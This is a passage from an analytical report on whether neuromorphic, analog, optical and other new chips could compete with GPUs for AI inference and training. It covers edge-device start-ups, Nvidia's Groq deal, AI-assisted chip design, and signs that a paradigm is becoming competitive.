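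| Paradigm | TRL for frontier inference | Main obstacle | Earliest inference use | Earliest training use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic | 4 | Algorithms | 2033 | 2040 |
| Thermodynamic | 2–3 | Algorithms | 2036 | 2040s |
| Reversible | 3 | Demand | 2033 | 2036 |
| Superconducting | 3 | Manufacturing | 2038 | 2040 |
| Quantum | 2 | Physics | After 2050 | After 2050 |

Algorithms are the least predictable obstacle. If one frontier lab found a sparse or sampling-based model as good as today's, it could bring neuromorphic or thermodynamic chips forward by years. No amount of spending on factories would have that effect. The model would also have to run much worse on GPUs than on the new chips, or the lab would have no reason to change its hardware.

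Demand for reversible logic is weak because it saves electricity, which is a small part of the cost of inference, by using more silicon, which is a large part. Its prospects would improve quickly if power stayed scarce and chips became cheap. Superconducting logic needs dense memory and a new production line. Chip-makers have solved similar problems before, but it usually took them more than a decade and a committed customer.

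Known quantum algorithms only reduce matrix multiplication from N³ steps to N², and faster hardware won't reduce the step count further. A quantum computer would therefore have to become hundreds of millions of times faster relative to GPUs before it could multiply a language model's matrices more cheaply.

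## Will new hardware enter through edge devices and inference?

Most alternatives to the GPU could not plausibly serve frontier labs before the 2030s, so their makers need money and practice until then. Many start-ups hope to get both from edge devices, which run AI models themselves instead of sending data to a data centre. Others sell to data centres from the start, but only chips for inference or for one part of it.

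### The case for starting at the edge

A battery-powered sensor may have only a few milliwatts to spare, and a robot or car has to carry its own power supply and get rid of the heat. Buyers of these devices will pay for efficiency, whereas electricity is only a small part of the cost of data-centre inference. Edge models are also small. Reuther and colleagues put chips that detect a spoken "wake word" in their lowest power class, and chips for cameras and small drones in the next. A doorbell camera that tells people from cats can tolerate noisy arithmetic that would spoil a long chain of reasoning.

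Katti and colleagues also think low-power devices are the most promising near-term use for neuromorphic chips. They cite a demonstration in which Intel's Loihi chip steered an insect-sized drone. The edge-first argument is that a company could sell such chips while it improves its yield, software and reliability, then build larger ones and compete with GPUs once the product is mature.

The argument resembles Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation from *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). Established firms keep improving their products for their best customers until the products are better than most buyers need. A newcomer sells a simpler product to customers those firms neglect, improves it and eventually takes the main market. The established firms could have responded but saw too little profit in doing so.

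In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* They asked roughly 80 industry experts whether each element of the theory was present in the 77 examples from Christensen's first two books. The counts in the first two rows come from Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), and the approximate shares come from King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017).

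| Element of the theory | Cases that fit | Does the market for AI chips fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Established firms were improving their products | 53 of 77 | Yes |
| The products had become better than customers needed | 17 of 77 | No, labs want more computing than they can get |
| Established firms were able to respond | Just over 60% | Yes, and Nvidia has responded |
| Established firms lost substantial market share | Just over 60% | Not so far |

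Only seven cases, or 9%, fitted all four elements. The method favoured the theory, because the examples were Christensen's own and the researchers counted an element as present when experts disagreed. But they also read the theory literally, and yes-or-no answers about decades-old events are a crude measure.

The study contradicts the idea that newcomers usually move from a niche into the main market. The edge-first argument can still hold, because it needs only a niche with enough revenue to cover costs.

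### Five companies that started at the edge

Mythic, EnCharge, BrainChip, Innatera and Syntiant all built unusual chips for small devices.

| Company | Kind of chip | Early market | Funding | Known sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic | Analog, with weights in flash cells | Cameras, drones and robots | About $300 million | Not known |
| EnCharge | Analog, using capacitors | Cars and surveillance, then laptops | Over $144 million | None published |
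| BrainChip | Digital, spiking | Sensors and audio | Listed on the Australian stock exchange | $1.89 million in 2025 |
| Innatera | Spiking, partly analog | Sensors | About $21 million by 2024 | Not known |
| Syntiant | Digital, with memory beside the arithmetic | Wake words in earbuds and phones | Over $100 million | More than 10 million chips by 2021 |

Mythic came close to failing. It raised $70 million in May 2021 to speed up mass production, bringing its total to $165.2 million (Vision Systems Design, 2021, *Mythic Raises $70 Million in Series C Funding*). Eighteen months later it had run out of money. Its head of engineering wrote that Mythic "ran out of runway with the investors before we could get to revenue" (Manners, 2022, *Mythic strapped for cash*). A $13 million round in 2023 kept it operating, and Mythic (2025) announced another $125 million under a new chief executive, Taner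 Ozcelik, who had built Nvidia's car business.

Honda joined that round and plans to develop a car chip with Mythic. Converge Digest's *Honda and Mythic to Co-Develop Analog AI SoC* (2026) reports that they aim for vehicle tests in the late 2020s and production in the early 2030s, about 20 years after Mythic's founding. Mythic now also promises data-centre chips, and investors rather than edge customers are funding that work. The company says that in internal tests its design produced up to 750 times as many tokens per second per watt as Nvidia's best GPUs on models with a trillion weights.

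In *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026), Ozcelik says that the analog chip can do only matrix multiplication, about 95% of the work, and that a German partner's digital design will do the rest. If energy use divides the same way, making the analog part 100 times as efficient would make the whole system only about 17 times as efficient, unless the digital part improves too.

EnCharge grew out of research at Princeton. When it came out of secrecy in December 2022, it was aiming at cars and surveillance, according to Joshi's *Encharge Recharges In-memory Compute*. The popularity of ChatGPT then led it to focus on laptops. It announced its first product, the EN100, in May 2025, but 18 months later Peddie (2026) found no published price, benchmark or shipments, as reported in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*. EnCharge's chief executive, Naveen Verma, told Investment Reports (2026) that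 he expected larger deployments towards the end of 2027, ten years after the laboratory breakthrough behind the chip.

The rest of the system can absorb much of an analog chip's efficiency advantage. Verma cites 150 trillion operations per second per watt for analog matrix multiplication, but Peddie calculates about 24 trillion for the whole EN100 card. If the EN100's analog arrays reach Verma's figure, they use only about 1.3 of the card's 8.25 watts.

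BrainChip received its first production batch of 2,000 AKD1500 chips in 2026 and had $20.3 million in cash at the end of June, down about $5 million in three months, according to The Motley Fool's *BrainChip posts Q2 cash, chips hit commercial production* (2026). It lost $20.47 million in 2025, nearly 11 times its revenue, according to Small Caps' *Brainchip Licenses Akida 2 IP to EDGEAI, Targeting Future Royalties*. BrainChip (2026) plans to put more than 2,000 chips into its own development boards and plug-in modules, so much of the early output is for customers who are still evaluating the product.

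Innatera, a Dutch company, launched a microcontroller with spiking circuits in 2025 and is at a similarly early stage. Syntiant has by far the largest volume of the five. In 2017 it planned to compute with analog flash cells, but the chips it later sold were digital. In 2024 it bought a microphone business for about $150 million, which took it further into consumer electronics rather than towards data centres.

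Five companies are too few to estimate a success rate, but the only one that sold millions of chips had dropped the new physics before doing so. None of the others has reported sales large enough to fund a data-centre processor.

Companies developing new hardware could also earn early income outside edge devices. Normal Computing, which develops thermodynamic chips, sells software to existing chip-makers. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's latest funding will go mainly towards its software business because entering chip-making is expensive.

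### Why success at the edge may not carry over

Memory is the most serious obstacle. An edge model can fit on a single chip, which then needs neither fast external memory nor links to other chips. According to Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (2026), a new design from the start-up TetraMem holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights in resistive memory. GLM-5.2, an open model with about 750 billion weights, would need nearly 12,000 of these chips.

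The alternative is to load the weights from external memory, as a GPU does, but then the speed of that memory limits how fast the model can run. The EN100's onboard memory supplies 68 gigabytes per second, about a fiftieth of an H100's. Peddie calculates that a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights could therefore generate no more than about ten tokens per second, however fast the analog arrays are.

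Edge software also solves a different problem from the software a frontier lab needs. A car-maker may run the same network for ten years, so the chip's supplier can tune that network by hand. Videantis, Mythic's digital partner, has a design in more than 30 million cars, and its managing director says the company still provides optimised functions and maps networks onto the chip for its customers. A frontier lab changes its models every few months and serves many users at once on the same chips.

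Sensor chips would also bring in little revenue. Ten million of them at $5 each would earn $50 million, about as much as 830 GPUs at $60,000. If each chip measured 5 square millimetres, the order would take only about 700 wafers, less than a day's output at a large factory. Engineers learn to raise yield by running wafers, so the order would give them little practice, and on an older process. BrainChip uses GlobalFoundries' 22-nanometre process and TetraMem a 12-nanometre one, while the leading AI chips use processes labelled 3 or 4 nanometres.

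Arm's processor designs are the best counterexample. They spread through phones from the 1990s, and Amazon began putting its own Arm-based processors in its data centres in 2018. But Arm designs were ordinary digital CMOS throughout. Phones also sell in large numbers at high prices, and their makers adopt each new generation of manufacturing technology early. Phones and laptops are therefore better preparation for data centres than sensors, so EnCharge's move to laptops makes sense.

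Some of what a company learns at the edge would transfer. An analog chip that worked for five years in hot cars would provide better evidence about drift and ageing than any laboratory test. But on Honda's timetable, that evidence would not exist until the second half of the 2030s.

### The two stages of inference

Data centres offer new hardware a more direct route than edge devices do, because the two stages of inference have different hardware needs. Arithmetic limits prefill (reading the prompt), while memory limits decode (writing the reply).

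A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes and just fits in an H100's memory. Reading all the weights from memory once takes about 21 milliseconds. Each token needs about 140 billion operations, which take the chip about 0.14 milliseconds at full speed. The table leaves out the stored record of the conversation.

| Task | Loading the weights | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a 2,000-token prompt | 21 ms | 283 ms |
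| Writing one token for one user | 21 ms | 0.14 ms |
| Writing one token for each of 32 users | 21 ms | 4.5 ms |

A processor that multiplied ten times as fast would cut prefill time substantially but save almost no time during decode for a single user. Even when the GPU serves 32 users together, no user gets more than about 48 tokens per second, because the GPU must reread all the weights at every step.

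Groq, an American start-up, built its chips for fast decode by keeping the weights in memory on the chip itself. According to Peddie, the latest version has 500 megabytes of this memory, with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second. The 70-gigabyte model would fill 140 of these chips, where one GPU would be enough, and GLM-5.2 would need about 1,500. If the 140 chips worked through the model one after another, reading the weights would take about 0.47 milliseconds per token. That allows roughly 2,100 tokens per second for one user, before counting the time to pass data between chips.

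### Nvidia and Groq

On 24 December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion, $13.1 billion more than Groq's valuation three months earlier (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Nvidia also hired many of Groq's staff, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. The licence is non-exclusive and Groq remains a separate company, an arrangement that tends to avoid the antitrust scrutiny of a takeover. Analysts quoted in Fierce Network's *Here's why Nvidia is dropping $20B on Groq's AI tech* thought Nvidia mainly wanted Groq's compiler, the software that plans every step of the chip's work in advance.

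About three months later, Nvidia presented Groq's design as a coprocessor for Vera Rubin, its newest GPU system. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that at a thousand tokens per second its rack of 72 linked GPUs "runs out of steam".

King concluded from the disruption study that "incumbent firms will seldom ignore new entrants", and Nvidia did not ignore Groq. Within months, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI hardware, had adopted Groq's approach as part of its own system, and it now decides how many of these chips to build and which customers get them. Investors in other new chips can reasonably hope for a similar deal, but Groq had spent nearly ten years developing digital chips that already worked for paying customers. A company with an analog prototype would have much less to sell.

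Optical processors, which suit prefill better than decode, could also serve as coprocessors. Peddie reports that Neurophos, an American start-up, plans to ship an optical processor with 768 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, for use alongside GPUs.

### Which way has the better record?

Start-ups pursuing data-centre inference have so far had far more success in data centres than edge companies have. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) named Groq, Mythic, Rain AI, Cerebras and Graphcore among the start-ups competing for Nvidia's inference business. Two of these five have clearly succeeded. Groq's technology is now in Nvidia's systems, and Cerebras has agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing capacity, nearly eight times the power that a tenth of OpenAI's inference needed at the end of 2025. SoftBank had already bought Graphcore, Rain AI ran into funding trouble in 2025, and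 Mythic survived on new investment.

The comparison is not quite fair, because Groq and Cerebras use digital CMOS, while most of the edge companies are also trying to make new physical methods of computing work. But Syntiant uses digital chips, and it has not moved up to data centres either. No company has yet brought analog or optical processors into large-scale inference by either route.

Edge chips mostly run fixed models, so developing them is little preparation for training. Data-centre inference chips have led to training chips before. Google's first TPU, in use from 2015, only ran finished models, and the second, announced in 2017, could also train them. That step took only two years because Google could change the number format and add fast links between chips while staying with digital CMOS.

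A new computing paradigm would move into training more easily from prefill, which processes the prompt, than from decode, which generates the reply, because prefill and training both depend mainly on arithmetic. An optical processor that handled prefill accurately would still need enough precision to update the weights during training. An analog chip that ran decode with fixed weights could succeed commercially without being any closer to training.

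## Could AI speed up the development of new hardware?

The dates in earlier sections are mostly based on the historical pace of hardware development. AI could greatly shorten the work done on computers, such as device simulation, circuit design, verification (checking that a design does what it should) and compiler writing, because an AI system can try an idea and see the result quickly. It would still have to wait for results when growing materials, processing wafers, testing reliability and building factories, which are physical processes.

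### Designing circuits

The best-known experiment in using AI to design chips is on floorplanning, the task of deciding where to put a chip's memory blocks and other large parts. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a system later named AlphaChip could do in under six hours what took human experts months. It placed the blocks one at a time and learned from a score based on the estimated wire length and crowding of the finished layout. Google said the layouts matched or beat human ones on power, speed and area.

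Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's published code for AlphaChip in 2023 and found that human experts, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes, often did as well or better. Google replied that the group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had tested it on outdated designs. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and kept it, with an addendum. Google has since used AlphaChip for 25 blocks of its Trillium TPU, with wires about 6% shorter than in human layouts. The tool is therefore useful to Google, but the dispute over whether it beats the best conventional software continues.

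Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best, made a smaller contribution in 2025. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, and Google added the change to an upcoming TPU, though according to Google's paper, the company's ordinary design software later found the same saving independently.

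OpenAI's first inference chip, Jalapeño, is a much larger test. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the team went from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later OpenAI paper, changes made by AI models shrank the circuits in the chip's vector units by about 13% and those in its matrix units by about 10%. One redesigned multiplier took up 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. On three public models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, based on each chip's rated power.

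Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison, so it is unclear how much the models shortened the schedule. SemiAnalysis takes the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but also credits OpenAI's spending, pragmatic choices and skilled team. OpenAI also had help from Broadcom, which has long experience of turning customers' designs into chips. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* points out that validation, yield, system integration and software all come after tape-out. OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production in August 2026 and planned to start using it by the end of the year, almost two years after its models first worked on the design.

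AI agents can also design a simple processor from a written description. In March 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its agent had turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a small processor in 12 hours. In simulations, the processor was about as fast as a budget laptop chip from around 2011. Verkor used a research design kit that no factory uses, so nobody could manufacture the layout directly. OpenAI's November 2026 work on chip design included a similar task, designing a processor core from a specification. Both companies used RISC-V, an open instruction set with public reference simulators, so an agent can automatically check its design's output against a simulator's. An agent designing an analog or superconducting processor would have no such reference.

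Agents can also write kernels, the finely tuned programs that a new chip needs. Jalapeño's team used them to get three models that were not in its original plan running well within two months. On selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. This supports the earlier point that agents reduce the software work needed for a new digital chip, although Jalapeño's designers had made the chip predictable so that AI could program it.

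### Simulating devices before building them

Chip designers normally rely on simulators calibrated to measurements of real transistors. That doesn't work for a device that nobody has made. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating a device's behaviour from quantum mechanics instead, without adjusting the physical parameters for each new device.

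In one example, researchers predicted how well a delta-layer tunnel junction would conduct, and a later experiment confirmed the prediction. The junction consists of extremely thin, heavily doped sheets inside silicon, separated by a small gap that electrons have to tunnel through. The method behind the prediction also reproduced measured currents in gate-all-around transistors.

The larger aim is to run the calculation backwards. Let F(p) be the electrical behaviour that the simulator predicts for a design p, which specifies the shape, materials and doping. If a circuit needs behaviour c*, the computer looks for the design that a factory could make and that minimises

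‖F(p) − c*‖

Each evaluation of F requires a computationally intensive simulation, so Mamaluy and colleagues suggest training a fast machine-learning model on some of the results. They would search with that model, then check the best candidates with the full simulator.

AI could help analog hardware in particular. An advanced transistor uses 30 to 50 attojoules (thousandths of a femtojoule) per switch, but a digital multiply-and-add takes at least 100,000 because it involves thousands of switches and their wiring. An analog cell could replace those switches with a few movements of charge. The best transistor for an analog cell would respond in exact proportion to its input and hold its charge well. Digital circuits need different properties, and nobody knows the ideal values for analog cells in advance.

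Mamaluy and colleagues have demonstrated the device simulations, but they describe the complete loop from material to AI system as "a proposed research program". A simulator of a perfect device also misses many factory problems. Intel's early high-k transistors, for example, worked poorly because the coating method left tiny gaps in the material.

### Growing, processing and testing

In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays, while software chooses the next recipe. They reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. A group of chemists then re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, the automated analysis had misread the X-ray patterns, and many of the products were known compounds whose atoms were arranged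 less regularly than the software assumed.

A material for chips must have the right composition and also withstand the manufacturing process. Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about 380,000 stable crystals in 2023, but calculated stability doesn't guarantee that a crystal can be made. Dale, Kazeev and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AI4X Roadmap*, a survey of AI across the sciences, that generative systems should concentrate on materials that laboratories can synthesise rather than idealised ones.

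The most striking figure on AI in materials research is probably unreliable. A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a student at MIT, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after getting an AI tool. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) now carries a note that MIT has no confidence in the paper's data.

If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, testing will become the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question facing policymakers and science funders.

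Reliability tests show why some waiting is hard to avoid. Engineers age chips quickly by heating them, and a common formula for the speed-up is

exp((E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test))

where the temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy barrier for the process that wears the chip out. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125°C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55°C. A 1,000-hour test, or about six weeks, therefore stands in for nearly nine years of use. However, engineers have to measure E for a new material, which takes several long tests at different temperatures, and too much heat causes failures that would never happen in normal use.

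Factories take even longer. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, using a process that it already ran in Taiwan. A company could speed up some physical steps by paying for priority, because wafers spend much of their time waiting in queues. But chip factories are already heavily automated and run day and night, so robots would help less there than in a chemistry laboratory.

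### How much faster could a 15-year path become?

Suppose a new device takes 15 years to develop, as in Gargini's rule, with 6 years of computer work and 9 years of physical work. This split is only an illustration. If AI speeds up the computer work by a factor of 10 and the physical work by a factor of 1.5, the total falls to 6/10 + 9/1.5 = 6.6 years. The table shows how the total changes with other speeds.

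| Speed of computer work | Speed of physical work | Total years |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 15 |
| 10 times | Unchanged | 9.6 |
| 10 times | 1.5 times | 6.6 |
| 100 times | 1.5 times | 6.1 |
| 10 times | 3 times | 3.6 |

Once the computer work is 10 times as fast, speeding it up further hardly matters. Even if the computer work took no time, the path would take 9 years without faster physical work. But making the physical work 3 times as fast instead of 1.5 times saves another three years.

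AI could shorten the physical work by reducing the number of attempts, even if no machine runs faster. At four months per attempt, 27 rounds of wafers made one after another take 9 years. If better simulation and analysis cut that to 18 rounds, the work would take 6 years, a 1.5-fold speed-up. Simulators like the one Mamaluy and colleagues use are therefore more valuable than the few months of calculation they save would suggest.

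The example treats computer and physical work as separate blocks, although in practice they alternate. It also assumes that the device eventually works. If it doesn't, AI might help the team find out sooner, which would free up money for other candidates but wouldn't bring any device closer to production.

### What software research suggests

AI research is the best-measured case of AI speeding up research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how well the company's coding agents handle its own research tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks the agents completed rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If AI's ability to do hardware design improves similarly, a 10-fold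 speed-up in the computer-based part of that work by the early 2030s seems reasonable.

Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models, which is the code a new chip needs most. The fast kernels for Jalapeño are consistent with this, since they were selected successes and engineers worked alongside the agents.

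Making researchers more productive doesn't speed up progress in the same proportion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and concludes that Anthropic is already progressing at least twice as fast with AI's help as it did before AI contributed much. According to O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold gain in their own productivity. By Amdahl's formula, a 12-fold speed-up of about 55% of the work would double overall progress if the rest went no faster.

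Both figures are rough, and METR's public report omits much of its most informative evidence. Software is a favourable case for AI speedups, because an experiment needs only computers and often finishes within days. AI can't speed up as much of the work in hardware research, so the gap between individual productivity and overall progress should be wider there.

### The feedback-loop debate

Some researchers expect AI to speed up its own progress. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, distinguish three feedback loops. AI could improve its own software, design better chips to run more AI on, or help build more chip factories. They expect the software loop to start first because it needs no new hardware. Cotra argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence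 within a year. A superintelligent system might learn much more from each laboratory experiment than people do.

History offers some support for the chip-technology loop. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Effort therefore doubled about four times while transistor density doubled roughly 21 times, or about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. If every doubling in chip performance also doubled the amount of AI research, each round of improvement would provide more than enough research for the next, and progress would accelerate.

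That return is now much lower. Imec's roadmap implies that density will double only about every seven years. If research effort keeps doubling roughly every ten years, each doubling of effort yields only about 1.4 doublings of density. If the return fell below 1, the loop would fade instead of accelerating. Better chip designs add further gains, but Bloom and colleagues measured effort as research spending, which pays for wafers and laboratories as well as thinking, and AI can double the thinking much more cheaply than the wafers.

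O'Shei argues that faster labour shifts the bottleneck to hardware and verification rather than removing the delays. The clearest precedent is EUV lithography, whose light source caused years of delay despite generous funding.

The two sides disagree mainly about how far extra thinking can replace experiments. If AI can choose experiments so well that a tenth as many are enough, the physical steps stop being the main limit. But factories and tests will still limit progress if each new material behaves in unexpected ways that show up only on wafers. The A-Lab and high-k transistors support the view that the physical steps will remain the main limit, while the successful tunnel-junction prediction is one example against it. For a new device material, physical limits seem likely to dominate at least into the early 2030s, because most of the tests take years to run, and most of the tools and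 factories take years to build and exist in fixed numbers.

### GPUs benefit too

AI is also improving the GPUs that newcomers must beat. In AMD's next flagship GPU, OpenAI's models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% in some blocks, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI says this amounts to a year of normal design progress in under five months. Ferreira (2026) treats that claim with some caution in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. AMD has already sent a design with some of the changes to the factory. It also uses OpenAI's early knowledge of future models to plan its GPUs, and agents help write its GPU code.

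As worked out earlier, a newcomer on a 15-year path to launch needs about 900 times the performance per dollar of today's GPUs to be twice as good as the GPUs available when it launches. Shortening the path to 6.6 years cuts this to about 30 times if GPUs keep improving at their past pace. If AI also makes GPUs improve 1.5 times as fast, the newcomer needs about 110 times. If GPU progress speeds up as much as the newcomer's path, about 2.3-fold, the newcomer needs about 900 times again.

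GPU makers have some advantages in using AI. Their chips are made with known processes that have accurate design kits, so agents can test changes quickly. They can also afford more computing. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of AI a day. At that rate, 250 working days would cost nearly $6 million per researcher, which few hardware start-ups could match.

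But GPUs have physical limits too. AI agents can design smaller multipliers, but faster high-bandwidth memory needs new memory chips and packaging, which have to be manufactured. AI might therefore widen the gap between how fast GPUs do arithmetic and how fast their memory supplies data, which would help paradigms that store the weights next to the arithmetic circuits.

How much AI could speed up development also depends on what holds each paradigm back. Neuromorphic and thermodynamic chips mainly lack suitable algorithms, and searching for those is computer work that frontier labs are already automating. Reversible chips in ordinary CMOS could gain from faster circuit design. Superconducting logic and carbon nanotubes would gain the least, because they need new production lines and materials that behave the same way across a whole wafer.

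## Which early signs would show that a paradigm is becoming competitive?

AI could bring forward the dates in the earlier sections, and faster GPU progress could push them back, so any forecast made in 2026 will need revising. Forecasters can base their revisions on leading indicators, which are measurable events that tend to come before wide adoption.

### Seven signs in rough order

The table lists seven signs in the order a new kind of processor would usually show them. The last column is a rough judgment of the time between each sign and the point when the processor runs a tenth of a frontier lab's inference.

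| Sign | Who publishes it | What would count | Lead (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-system measurement | Developers, in journals and at chip conferences | Half the energy per token of a current GPU server, on a public model with at least 70 billion weights | 5–8 |
| Process design kit | The chip factory | A kit open to any customer, with formulas fitted to measurements of the new device | 4–6 |
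| Independent benchmark | Organisers of tests such as MLPerf | A win per watt or per dollar over the GPUs in the same round, on a large language model | 2–4 |
| Built-in software support | PyTorch and serving programs such as vLLM | Code for the chip in the main version, and new models running within days of release | 1–3 |
| Repeat purchase | Labs, suppliers and their financial filings | A second, larger order from the same frontier lab | 1–2 |
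| Second supplier | Chip-makers and the trade press | Two companies shipping interchangeable parts | 0–2 |
| Wafer volume | Factory owners and market researchers | Thousands of wafers a year for data-centre use | 0–1 |

One early sign would be a whole-system measurement showing that a new processor halves a server's energy use. The measurement has to include memory, converters and any cooling, and the server has to handle many users at once. This is a demanding test because, by the earlier calculation, even a processor 100 times as efficient as a GPU would cut a site's power only about 2.3-fold.

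**Process design kit.** A process design kit gives outside designers the models they need to simulate a new device. *Workshops on Extreme Scale Design Automation (ESDA) Challenges and Opportunities* (2020) argues that nobody can identify promising replacements for CMOS without device models and simulation tools. High-volume production can take years to follow, as it did for one optical-link technology. In 2022, Tower, an Israeli chip manufacturer, let outside designers use a process that combines lasers with silicon. Semiconductor Today's *NewPhotonics and Tower begin high-volume shipments of laser-integrated, serviceable optical engine PICs* reports the first high-volume product made with it in September 2026, about four years later.

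**Independent benchmark.** MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the best-known set of AI hardware tests. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy, so an analog chip couldn't gain speed by giving worse answers. In its June 2026 round, MLCommons (2026) added a model with 21 billion weights that can be trained on a single eight-GPU server, so a start-up can enter without building a cluster. None of the 24 organisations in that round sells optical, analog or neuromorphic processors.

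Entering MLPerf means little unless the chip wins on the kind of model that labs now run. MLCommons' *New MLPerf Inference v4.1 Benchmark Results Highlight Rapid Hardware and Software Innovations* (2024) lists two chips from Untether AI, which was closing down a year later. Graphcore also took part, and in 2021 it reported training a standard image-recognition network slightly faster than an Nvidia server. Cerebras has succeeded without taking part. Google, which trains frontier models on its TPUs, has skipped rounds too. Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google did not enter its TPU v7 in the April 2026 inference round.

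The performance that a new paradigm must beat also rises quickly. Rißka reports in *MLPerf Inference v6.1* that results in September 2026 were about 5.7 times as high as a year earlier. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system was up to 2.5 or 3.7 times as fast as its GB300 system, depending on the test. But each new GPU draws up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,400, so performance per watt was about 1.5 or 2.3 times as high.

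In a different test, MLPerf Endpoints, Nvidia reported a more than tenfold gain per watt on AI agent workloads (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). Results depend heavily on the task, and The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) warns that chip-makers choose different models and settings to show their products at their best. Endpoints may still suit unusual hardware because it can test any AI service that other programs can call, whatever hardware the service runs on (MLCommons, *Benchmark Suite Results*).

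**Built-in software support.** Compatibility with PyTorch is weak evidence that a paradigm is becoming competitive, because a chip-maker can write its own plug-in. Even the tiny optical processor that Meyer and colleagues built runs from PyTorch. Support in PyTorch's main version is stronger evidence, because PyTorch's developers then have to keep the chip's code working as the framework changes.

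A **repeat purchase** is a stronger sign than a first order, which may be an experiment. A lab that orders again has measured the chip's real cost on its own models, which outsiders can't do. A purchase is weaker evidence of the chip's quality when the seller adds a financial incentive. In October 2025, for example, AMD offered OpenAI up to 160 million AMD shares at a cent each as part of a deal for 6 gigawatts of GPUs.

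**A second supplier** makes buyers less vulnerable to one factory failing or raising its prices. It also shows that another company has examined the technology and thinks it can make money from it.

Wafer orders come too late to be much use as a warning. At the 59% yield calculated earlier, a wafer holds about 38 good chips the size of an H100. A tenth of OpenAI's inference at the end of 2025 would take 87,000 of them, or about 2,300 wafers, which a large factory can make in a few days. If each chip had an eighth of the H100's speed, the same work would take about 18,000 wafers.

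### Signs that mislead

A large funding round is weak evidence that a paradigm is becoming competitive. Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and a few to make up the losses, so they may put a lot of money into a company with a small chance of success. Unconventional AI raised its first round before it had shown any hardware, and Graphcore attracted few customers despite ample funding.

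Peak operations per second assume that every arithmetic unit is busy, but memory rarely supplies data fast enough for that. Reuther and colleagues note that Groq's chips, made with an old 12-nanometre process, often outperform rivals made with newer ones. Peak figures are useful for sorting chips into broad classes, such as sensors and data-centre cards, as their survey does.

Paper counts are the hardest of the three to interpret, because semiconductor research has grown a great deal without producing a successor to CMOS. *International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research* (2026), from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, counts more than 100,000 papers in 2024, three times as many as 20 years earlier.

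A fast-growing research topic may be far from a product. *Hot topics in chip design and fabrication research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), searched nearly 86,000 groups of related papers for large, fast-growing ones. It found 28 that involved chips, many of them about possible successors to today's technology, including neuromorphic computing and photonics. The photonics papers cover both optical links and optical processors, so their number can't show which of the two is advancing.

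Ahn, a data scientist, and his group studied successors to CMOS by tracking later papers that cited the key papers in the 2022 IRDS roadmap. Over ten years, paper counts grew fastest for transistors with channels a few atoms thick and for topological insulators, the materials used in topological transistors. Neither type of transistor is near volume production. In the same data, the lead in most of these fields has passed from the United States to China. Paper counts are therefore better evidence of where a future supplier might come from than of when it will have a product.

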